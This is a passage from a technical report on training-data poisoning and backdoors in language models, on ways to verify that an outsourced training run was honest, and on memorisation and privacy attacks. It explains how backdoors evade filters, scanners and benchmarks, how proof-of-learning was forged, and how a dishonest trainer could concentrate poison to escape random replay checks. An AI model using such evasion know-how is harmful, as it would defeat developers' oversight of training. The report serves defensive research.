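They suggest removing comments during text extraction or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Dropping every page with comments would remove 3.4% of the pages, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and the attacker could still publish on their own sites or buy expired domains. Restricting collection to well-supervised sources would remove far more. Wikipedia, for example, makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the Olmo 3 pretraining collection, and it is also open to poisoning.

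### Dataset provenance records

A provenance record for a dataset lists where each item came from, when someone collected it, its hash, and every later change. If a source turns out to be malicious, the team can find everything that source supplied and identify which training runs used it. Without such a record, a team whose files were scattered across personal directories, as Apertus's were, would have to search those directories for the source's data.

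When the record includes hashes, it catches every later change to the content, though it also raises false alarms, as seen in Conceptual Captions. It does not catch a document that was malicious from the start, because the record of that document can be accurate. An attacker can also run an honest website for years before adding poisoned content.

### Removing duplicates

In tests by Graf and colleagues, deduplication had no effect on how many poisoned pages survived, because their filter compared whole documents. Two different articles did not count as duplicates even if the same comment appeared under both. Deduplication would still stop an attacker who posted the same page thousands of times.

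An attacker who writes whole documents can also vary them. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write their documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles. Finer deduplication could catch repeated passages but would also delete harmless ones, such as quotations, licences and standard instructions.

### Anomaly filters

The ordinary cleaning filters reject most poisoned pages, but mainly because they reject most pages, whether or not they are poisoned. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments.

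Filters designed to find poison can do better. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for datasets of images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best of three rival filters removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones.

Even the better result may not stop an attack that needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. Suppose a million examples include 250 poisoned ones. A filter with *TraceGuard*'s average rates would remove 246 of them, along with about 54,000 clean examples. To have 250 left after filtering, the attacker would need to plant about 15,600. That makes the attack harder, but the attacker can also test examples against any filter whose code is public and plant only those that pass.

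Fluent poisoned text is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three text anomaly detectors on a fine-tuning set that was about 2% poisoned. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of examples. In most configurations, the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, because these looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

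In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues gave the defender even more information. They told one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer general questions concisely. They then deleted every answer with a visible reference to the target. Other models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target. None of the 11 data defences they tested reliably prevented this. One defence used a language model that was given the target and an exact description of the attack, and another rewrote every answer in different words. Similar filters did stop more conventional attacks.

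This attack requires control of a large part of the data. In most experiments every example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the percentage of examples poisoned rather than the number. The attack is therefore a poor way to target a web-scale pretraining set, but it could work on a fine-tuning set whose answers all come from one outside model. The text may look normal, so a record of which model wrote it is one of the few useful clues.

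### Tests on trusted data

A *held-out test* uses questions that were not in the training data. If the team also keeps the questions out of the attacker's reach, the test fairly measures ordinary performance. It can reveal widespread damage, like the drop in text performance that led the Apertus team to discard its faulty run.

Standard benchmarks seldom reveal a backdoor, because their questions do not contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. *Winter Soldier* (2025) likewise found no significant difference between poisoned and clean models on standard benchmarks.

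Backdoors may have faint side effects. In *ToxScreen* (2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean models fine-tuned in the same way. Average scores differed by no more than about 2.5%, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, differed by as much as 10%. Some backdoors raised the TruthfulQA score and others lowered it. A developer would need a matching clean model to notice this, and normal differences between training runs could cause false alarms. An attacker who knows the tests can also check that the poison doesn't affect the scores.

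### Searching for a backdoor

Other tools examine the finished model for signs of a hidden trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models memorising their poisoned examples. When the scanner prompts such a model with the special markers that normally frame a chat, the model may reproduce pieces of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tries the suspicious pieces as inputs. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much more predictable. Incomplete triggers often work too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact text.

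According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner was less reliable when the hidden behaviour varied, as when a model writes insecure code. It also needs access to the model's weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

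Hughes and colleagues tried a simpler search on models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. They added each of about 24,000 short strings to a set of prompts and ranked the strings by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases, but they had put it on the list themselves, so a defender who didn't know it could do worse. Testing every ordered pair of those strings would take about 576 million trials.

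Their search also produced many false leads. In one model, a typical unrelated string led to harmful answers on 53% of the test prompts. That is a reason not to release the model, but it does not show that anyone planted a backdoor.

Another method looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights that fine-tuning has changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method detected every backdoor tested, but wrongly flagged two of six clean models when they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but the threshold for one model family still depended on a single clean model.

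*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that finds text related to the trigger. In one test model, the search found phrases about deployment, the right subject, but none of them activated the backdoor. Such a result could help a human investigator but would not be enough for an automatic pass or fail.

An adaptive attacker can use a topic as the trigger, or make the model's triggered response vary. Some poisoning has no trigger, such as teaching a model to write insecure code in general. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that a search for triggers cannot find this kind of poisoning.

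An insider who controls training can also try to hide the backdoor's traces. Hughes and colleagues did this by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on clean prompts. Many backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked. Those that disabled its refusals mostly failed, and every 8-billion-parameter model in the test lost much of its general ability.

### Going back to a clean checkpoint

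A developer who finds poisoned data can remove it and retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model first trained on it, because that checkpoint contains nothing learned from the data. This works only if the developer knows where all the poisoned data was, has kept the checkpoint and can show that nobody has altered it.

Undoing poison spread through pretraining takes a lot of retraining. If 250 poisoned documents are at random positions, the first appears on average about 0.4% (1/251) of the way through the run. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would be fewer than 3,000 steps out of at least 650,000, so the team would have to repeat almost the whole run. A false alarm would lead to just as much retraining. Poison in a fine-tuning set takes less work to undo, because the team can start again from the pretrained model. In either case, any poison the team fails to find will also enter the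 new run.

Continuing to train on clean data takes less compute but is less reliable. Souly and colleagues kept training their language-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of clean fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end.

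Deleting parts of the model is also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads (the components that relate words to each other), backdoors that disabled refusals succeeded about half as often, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter.

### The 2025 government guidance

The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies covers both altered and poisoned data. The table groups the measures by what they can do.

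| Recommended measure | Changes made after hashing | Poison present before hashing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hash each item and check it at download | Detects them | No help |
| Sign the original data and every revision | Detects unauthorised ones | No help |
| Keep a signed record to which people can only add entries | Shows what changed | Helps trace the source |
| Delay snapshots or randomise their order | No help | Catches some short-lived edits |
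| Inspect, filter and deduplicate data before training | May catch obvious ones | Catches some |
| Accept an item only if many websites carry it | No help | Forces the attacker to control many sites |
| Combine the answers of several models | Helps if most models did not use the altered data | Helps if most models did not use the poisoned data |
| Add more clean data | Little help | Depends on the attack |

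Later evidence counts against some of the guidance's advice on poisoning. The guidance recommends adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that even large increases in clean data did not stop their backdoors. More clean data may still help against attacks that depend on the percentage of poisoned data, like the one by Draganov and colleagues.

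The guidance also suggests that an abrupt change in a model's performance is more likely than a gradual one to indicate an attack. This may help detect crude poisoning, but a backdoor can leave measured performance unchanged until someone uses the trigger.

The agencies call filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They ask suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, but a supplier can honestly certify data that contains compromised material it doesn't know about. They advise organisations that cannot properly check web-crawled data to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. Developers of large language models would struggle to follow this advice. For example, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3.

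## Proving that a training run was done as stated

A developer with sound data and code may still pay someone else to do the training. A hospital, for instance, might hire a company to fine-tune an open model on its discharge letters. The company returns the weights, a bill for 10,000 training steps, and a statement of the data, code and settings it used. But the company could have skipped a third of the steps to save money, or added a few hundred examples to plant a backdoor. The hospital did not observe the training, so it needs evidence that the run matched the statement.

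The company is the *trainer* here and the hospital is the *verifier*. A regulator that checks a developer's claim that it left out certain data is also a verifier.

### What the trainer commits to

Before anyone can check the statement, the trainer has to fix exactly what the statement refers to. It does this by publishing *commitments*, which are short values, usually hashes, that it cannot later match to different content. A full set covers the starting weights, the data, the code, the settings, the order in which the run uses the examples and, once the run ends, the finished weights. If the trainer left the order open, it could repeat the run with many different orders and keep the result with a side effect it liked.

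For a large dataset, the usual commitment is the root of a *Merkle tree*. The trainer hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. The trainer can then show that a record belongs to a dataset of about a million records while keeping the others secret. To do so, the trainer supplies that record and 20 hashes, from which the verifier recomputes the root.

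### Proof of the process and proof of the result

Proof that a run followed its stated process does not show that the model is good, because a trainer can also prove that they followed a flawed process or trained on data that someone else had poisoned. Likewise, a good test score does not show how the model was trained.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only the trained model's score on a test. The trainer commits to its weights, an auditor then chooses some test text, and the trainer proves what the model scores on that text without revealing the weights. Because the trainer commits first, it cannot adapt the model to the test. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens of text, the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. These times do not depend on the length of the training run.

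Such a proof could show whether the hospital's model is as accurate as the company says, but not whether the company ran the 10,000 steps. A model with a backdoor would probably also pass.

### Signed records of each stage

The simplest evidence about the training process is a signed record of each stage's inputs and outputs. Tan and colleagues propose in-toto statements in which the trainer would record the data, code, settings, hardware and software environment, along with the run's times, logs and output files.

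Atlas, the framework by Spoczynski and colleagues, automates this for a whole pipeline:

1. A small program beside the training job hashes every input and compares the hashes with known good values.
2. While the stage runs, the program logs changes to the settings and weights.
3. When the stage ends, the program hashes the outputs and signs a record of the whole stage.
4. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so the records form a chain back to the raw data.
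5. A public log, to which people can add entries but not change them, stores the record.

A verifier can follow the chain back from the released model, and a file that someone swapped between stages will not match its hash. But whoever controls the recording program can sign a record of a run that never happened. The signature is still of some use to the hospital, because the company cannot later change its account of the run.

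### Hardware attestation of the run

To stop the trainer from inventing records, Atlas runs the pipeline inside Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment, and signs the records with a key generated there. The hospital checks the attestation to confirm that genuine hardware started the agreed program. That program reports the hashes of the data it read and the weights it wrote.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time. Spoczynski and colleagues tried it on BERT, a small language model, and on a search-ranking model built on 2-billion-parameter base models. Larger models need protected GPUs, which slow training more. The verifier needs little compute in either case, since it mostly checks signatures and hashes.

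Hardware attestation may be weaker evidence here than when a customer uses it to check a cloud company, because the trainer is now the party being checked and may own the server and be free to open it. Atlas excludes physical attacks, such as TEE.fail, from its scope. Attestation is stronger evidence if the trainer rents its machines from a cloud company that has no stake in the result.

Chantasantitam and colleagues built EVOLVE, published in November 2026, to detect tampering during a run, which an ordinary attestation misses. It modifies the program so that nearly every write to memory first passes through a small monitor in the virtual machine's firmware. If any code other than the operation the verifier requested writes to the output, the monitor marks the run as failed. The final attestation covers the input, the output and this mark.

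EVOLVE does not yet work for training. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested it with small classifiers that were already trained, the largest of them 29 megabytes. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Each monitored write took about half a microsecond. At that rate, writing 70 billion parameters once, one at a time, would take almost ten hours, and a training run updates them at every step. EVOLVE also monitors the main processor, but most training happens on GPUs.

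### Replaying selected segments

A verifier who does not want to rely on the trainer's hardware can repeat some of the work:

1. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments, and commits to all of them.
2. After the run, the verifier picks some segments at random.
3. For each one, the trainer hands over the checkpoints at its start and end, and the data it used.
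4. The verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

Each segment must start from the checkpoint that ended the previous one, so the trainer cannot hide a jump between segments. The verifier needs the data and suitable machines, or a trusted auditor that has both. The trainer needs a lot of storage. 1,000 full checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model would take up about 1.2 petabytes.

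The chance of catching a forgery depends on how much the trainer forged. If f of N segments are forged and the verifier replays n at random, the chance of missing every forged one is

P(miss) = C(N − f, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Take a run with 1,000 segments, of which 10 are forged. Replaying 100 misses all ten about 35% of the time, and replaying 300 misses them about 3% of the time. If only one segment is forged, replaying 100 catches it just 10% of the time, and the verifier would have to replay 950 to catch it 95% of the time.

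Replay is therefore much better at catching skipped work than sabotage. A company that skips 30% of the work has to forge 300 of the 1,000 segments, and replaying only ten segments would expose it about 97% of the time.

These figures assume that the verifier recognises a forged segment whenever it replays one. This is difficult because replaying even an honest segment seldom gives exactly the same numbers.

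### Why two honest runs differ

Processors store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit format:

(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Repeating a training run on a different type of GPU can produce different weights, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In 32-bit floating point, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU group them differently, so the gradients come out slightly different. The next step then starts from slightly different weights, and the gap can grow.

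A verifier who insisted on an exact match would reject honest trainers. The usual solution is to accept a segment if the distance between the replayed and claimed weights is below a tolerance δ:

‖w_replayed − w_claimed‖ ≤ δ

The trainer can then alter every segment, as long as each change stays below δ. A single distance can also hide a large change to a few parameters. If 25 million parameters each differ by 0.000001, the distance is 0.000001 × √25,000,000 = 0.005. Changing one parameter by 0.005, which is 5,000 times the normal difference, gives the same distance.

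Longer segments need a larger tolerance, which lets a dishonest trainer change more without being detected. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured this by tampering with the fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to change chosen predictions. They made the largest change that would still pass a distance check. None of the attacks worked with one-step segments, 13% worked with 100-step segments, and all of them worked with 2,000-step segments. On ResNet-152, an image model, 60% worked even with one-step segments.

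*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method that removes the differences instead of tolerating them. The trainer records its rounding decisions so that an auditor with different hardware can reproduce the same numbers. Su and colleagues calculated that, for their fine-tuning job, this method would need 4.75 times as much extra computing as their own and more than 1,100 times as much storage.

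### How researchers broke proof-of-learning

The best-known replay scheme is *proof-of-learning*, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The trainer keeps checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The verifier replays the largest updates in each pass through the data, assuming that a forged jump would be large, and accepts them if the replayed weights are close enough to the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a history would take at least as much work as honest training, because nobody knows how to run gradient descent backwards from the finished weights.

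In 2022, Zhang and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that someone who had copied a finished model could forge a proof of its training without running the training backwards. The forger could invent a series of checkpoints leading up to the model, then adjust the training examples slightly until an update from each checkpoint landed close enough to the next to pass verification. This took less computing than training the model.

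The following year, Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the original designers, published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Their forgeries took even less computation and worked under more verification settings. One exploited the rule for choosing which updates to check. The forger made a few large honest updates, which the verifier would check, and invented the rest. Another used a tiny learning rate so that every update was small enough to pass.

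The failed assumption was that inventing a history that passes the check takes as much work as producing one honestly. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove this assumption for any such scheme without a better theory of how deep networks learn. Later designs rely on it less. If the trainer must commit to the data and its order before the run, it cannot adjust the examples afterwards, and if the verifier picks segments at random, the trainer cannot know which ones to do honestly.

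### OVIG

OVIG uses both of these precautions and replaces the single distance with a profile of differences, from the smallest to the largest. To set the tolerance, someone repeats a short stretch of honest training on different processors before the run, records how much the gradients differ, and multiplies the resulting profile by three for safety. Su and colleagues used ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD.

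The trainer then does the run and records commitments to its checkpoints on a public blockchain. A random draw chooses the segments to replay only after the commitments are recorded. Each member of a committee replays the chosen segments, computes the gradient at its own end point and at the trainer's claimed end point, and checks the differences against the profile. The segment passes if most members accept it.

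In tests, the check detected every case of four kinds of cheating: dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, training at lower precision and altering the inputs. An attacker who knew the profile and stayed within it changed none of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B, compared with 86% without the check. Without the safety factor, no test wrongly rejected more than 0.433% of honest steps. With the safety factor, the highest rate was 1.1%, when the profile came from a different dataset.

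Su and colleagues estimate that replaying 5% of a million-step run with a five-member committee adds 14.3% to the total computation, excluding the initial measurements. Using segments of 2,000 steps instead of one step reduces the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. But in the run behind these estimates, the trainer updated only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters, and training all of them would require far larger checkpoints.

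The hospital would also have to trust that most committee members are honest and let every member see the discharge letters, since OVIG does not keep data private during a check. OVIG does not address attacks on the optimiser's running averages.

### Training Witnesses

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move the replay to the trainer's own machine, where a checking program runs beside the training job:

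1. At every step, the program computes a small summary of the weights before and after the update, and hashes the optimiser's data and the batch.
2. It signs these values and adds them to a chain in which each record contains a hash of the previous one.
3. Once it has fixed the values for a step, a random draw decides whether to replay that step. About 1% of steps are chosen.
4. An outside verifier checks the chain, the random draws, the results of the replays and the link to the released weights.

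The outside verifier can check the records on one processor core as they arrive, without retraining anything, and can also ask whether the run used a particular piece of text. Repeating the steps on the same machine should avoid most of the differences between processors. The trainer has to register every attempt, and an abandoned run counts as a failure, so the trainer cannot keep repeating a dishonest run until the random draws miss the forged steps.

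For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. This overhead is much smaller than that of keeping a full checkpoint for every step. However, the setting was favourable because much of the checking could happen while the GPUs waited for data from each other.

The protocol's weak point is the checking program, which runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and keys with white-box cryptography and assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate it. White-box cryptography has a poor record. Researchers broke a well-known early design in 2004, a year after it was published. The formal version of the protocol replaces the disguised program with one that produces a cryptographic proof of its own work, but this is slower.

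### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* establishes that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The hospital could use one to show a regulator how it trained a model while keeping its letters secret. The verifier has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not the trainer, its hardware or an auditor. For a training run, a proof works roughly as follows:

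1. The trainer commits to the starting weights, the data and the settings.
2. It rewrites every training step as equations between whole numbers. With a scale of 16,384, for example, a parameter of 0.4988 becomes 8,172. Functions that are hard to write as equations become tables, and the trainer proves that each value it used is in the table.
3. It runs the step and commits to every intermediate value.
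4. It encodes these values as polynomials and answers questions about them at random points, which it cannot predict.
5. It combines the proofs for all the steps into one short proof.

Checking a few random points is enough because an error anywhere changes the polynomial almost everywhere. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at at most d points. If the degree is a million and there are about 2^255 possible points, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one at a random point is less than 1 in 10^70. A proof that covers every step will therefore almost certainly expose a single forged step, which replay can easily miss.

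Producing these proofs takes extra computation and memory. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the proofs use large whole numbers, while GPUs are built for fast low-precision arithmetic. The trainer must also account for every intermediate value. With these proofs, one adapter fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the program handles one layer at a time.

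Early systems could prove training only for small models. A 2023 system took 72 seconds to produce a 350-megabyte proof for one pass of logistic regression (a simple statistical model) over 262,144 records. *zkDL* (2023) extended proofs to neural networks. According to Liu and Sharma, it could prove an update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second. Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed about 15 minutes per step for a network of similar size, but its proof stays small however many steps it covers.

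Proofs for language models became more practical when researchers limited them to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights. In October 2025, Akgül, Borg and colleagues reported in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that proving one step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds, depending on how many weights they added. At the faster speed, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours to prove, plus about nine minutes to combine the proofs. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in under 200 milliseconds. The trainer can also prove that it followed data rules, such as a 5% limit on medical records, without showing which records it used.

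Xia and colleagues note that these results are hard to compare with others because the model's size is missing. The system also accepts each updated number if it falls within a stated tolerance, one part of which is 0.003 by default. If that part applies to every parameter at every step, as the definition suggests, it is larger than many ordinary updates, such as the gradient step at the start of this report, which moved a parameter by 0.0012. A dishonest trainer might then have plenty of room to steer the model without breaking the cryptography.

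The largest models with a reported proof of training have 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues include in their survey, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, a 1,000-step job that runs in about four minutes would take almost three days to prove. This is far too slow for pretraining. The larger Olmo 3 model took at least 650,000 steps, which would take more than five years to prove at the same rate, and each of those steps does far more work than a LoRA step.

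### Trust, cost and scale

The table separates replay by outsiders from replay on the trainer's machine, because the verifier has to trust different things.

| Approach | What the verifier must trust | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the verifier | Largest model tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed records alone | The trainer, who signs them | Hashing and logging | Checking signatures and hashes | 2 billion parameters (Atlas, which adds a TEE) |
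| Hardware attestation | The chip makers, the program, and that nobody tampered with the server | Under 8% more time in Atlas; 11% to 48% on servers with eight protected GPUs | Checking signatures and hashes | 70 billion, fine-tuned on protected GPUs |
| Replay by outsiders (OVIG) | Most of the committee | Storing checkpoints and paying a deposit | Repeating part of the run; with the trainer's share, 14.3% more computing | 4 billion, with 24.9 million trained |
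| Replay on the trainer's machine (Training Witnesses) | The disguised checking program | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | One processor core | 2.02 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and its software | About 1,000 times as long per step | Under a second for a combined proof | 13 billion, LoRA only |

### Backdoors that need only a few steps

A saboteur may need to forge only a small part of a training run. In a 10,000-step run of an image model, Su and colleagues picked ten predictions to change and tampered with 100 steps for each. All ten predictions changed, while the model's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. If the 100 steps for one prediction made up one segment out of 100, a verifier who replayed ten segments at random would miss them 90% of the time.

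The 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens. Training the larger Olmo 3 model used about 8 million tokens per step, so a trainer could fit all 250 documents into one step. A verifier who checked a random 1% of steps would miss the poison 99% of the time if it were all in one step, but only about 8% of the time (0.99^250) if it were spread over 250 steps. This gives a dishonest trainer a reason to concentrate the poison, though a backdoor learned in a single step might not last through later training.

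OVIG tries to make up for a low detection rate with a deposit that the trainer loses if it fails a check. This works less well when the backdoor itself is valuable. Suppose a check catches the forgery 5% of the time and wrongly fails an honest trainer 0.5% of the time. Leaving aside the fee and any savings on training, the deposit must be at least

(1 − 0.05) / (0.05 − 0.005) ≈ 21

times what the backdoor is worth to the trainer. For a backdoor worth $1 million, that is about $21 million. The deposit that Su and colleagues calculated for their own fine-tuning job, when checking 5% of it, was about $490.

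A verifier worried about sabotage therefore needs a method that covers every step. Replaying the whole run would work but take about as much computation as the training. Hardware attestation takes far less, but the verifier must trust the machine. A zero-knowledge proof requires no such trust but is practical only for small fine-tuning jobs.

None of these methods helps if the trainer adds the poisoned documents to the dataset before committing to it, because the run then matches the statement exactly.

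## What a trained model reveals, and what differential privacy promises

A training run can pass every check described so far and still produce a model that completes a real patient's discharge letter, as the hospital's model did.

A model has *memorised* a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. *Extraction* means getting the model to output that piece. *Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which may be possible without recovering any of its text. Extracting a long, unusual passage is good evidence that the model memorised it. Failing to extract a passage is weaker evidence that the model did not memorise it, because a different prompt might work.

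The mere presence of a record in the training data can be sensitive. If an HIV clinic trains a model only on its own patients' letters, anyone who can tell that a particular patient's letter was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis.

### How much a model can memorise

Memorisation is hard to measure on ordinary text because a model that has learned English can predict much of a sentence it has never seen. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it.

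Across hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, the estimated capacity for memorisation was about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorised their training data until they reached this limit. With more data, they memorised less about individual examples and began to learn general patterns.

If the same rate holds for larger models, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model could store about 31.5 gigabytes. That is roughly one sixtieth of a bit for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its first training run, so it could have memorised only a small part of them. A fine-tuning set is much smaller. The hospital might have 100,000 letters of 3,000 characters, about 300 megabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters could store 3.6 gigabytes. Pretraining will already have used some of that capacity, but many of the letters could still fit.

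### Extraction

Research on extracting training data from large language models largely goes back to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021). In the now-standard test, researchers give a model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of an exact continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

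p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, p is only about 0.5%. A probability of 1% or more is therefore a strong sign of memorisation.

Researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. But 90.89% of the first Harry Potter novel lay in passages that the model would continue word for word at least 1% of the time, and 43.26% lay in passages it would continue word for word at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Given just the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, the model could reproduce nearly the whole book.

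As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published after the model's training. For one novel, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed their 0.1% threshold, so the high scores for older books are unlikely to be luck. The difference between the two novels also shows that a low average is a poor guide to the risk to a particular record.

Exact matching misses some leaks. A letter about a patient reproduced with one word changed would not match the original, but it would be just as damaging to the patient. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the model had no measurable chance of continuing a passage exactly, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits.

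Safeguards in commercial chatbots reduce extraction but do not rule it out. In 2025 experiments reported in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of the same Harry Potter novel from one of four commercial models, though most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

Famous novels are probably an extreme case, because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. A discharge letter that appears once in a huge dataset should be much harder to extract. The risk rises if the hospital fine-tunes on a small set of letters for several passes.

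### Membership inference

A model usually predicts text a little better if it was trained on that text, but some text is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on it. The strongest attacks therefore train many *reference models*, some with the record and some without it, and check which group the target model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models for this purpose, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters each, on a collection of web text called C4. They measured success by *AUC*, the chance that an attack scores a random member of the training set higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

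The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the target model was trained for one pass over its data, as is common in pretraining, and reached 0.797 for a model trained for ten passes. Each attack used 128 reference models, which would be far too expensive against a leading commercial model, so most real attackers would probably do worse.

In one test, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that the attack rated most likely to be members, and 713 of them were. They could not extract any of the 713 in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore reveal that a record was in its training data even when it is very unlikely to repeat that record, and a hospital that tests only for extraction would miss this.

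Fine-tuned models are more exposed. An attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.826. On one dataset it identified 19.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. In a pool of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would correctly flag 198 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. The attacker would miss most members but could be fairly sure about those flagged.

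### Why removing names is not enough

The hospital could delete names, addresses and patient numbers before training. This would make an extracted letter less harmful, but the remaining details may still identify the patient. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a NIST draft by Near and Darais (2023), recounts how Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in 1997 by matching records without names to public voter lists by gender, birth date and postal code. She later estimated that these three facts alone uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

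Matching anonymous data to named people used to require structured data or hours of manual investigation. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated it for ordinary prose in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They removed links and other direct identifiers from the data of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

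Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their real names are easier to find than people who try to hide. They also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists, after the publisher had partly redacted the text. It appears to have identified nine of the scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

A discharge letter might mention a rare illness, a job and the date of a car accident. Those details may identify the patient, depending on what else a reader can find, which the hospital cannot know in advance. Deleting names also does little against membership inference if the attacker already has a copy of the letter.

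### The definition of differential privacy

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition of privacy that does not depend on which details are identifying. *Differential privacy* (DP) requires each possible result of an analysis to be about equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data. An analysis can meet this requirement only if it includes some randomness.

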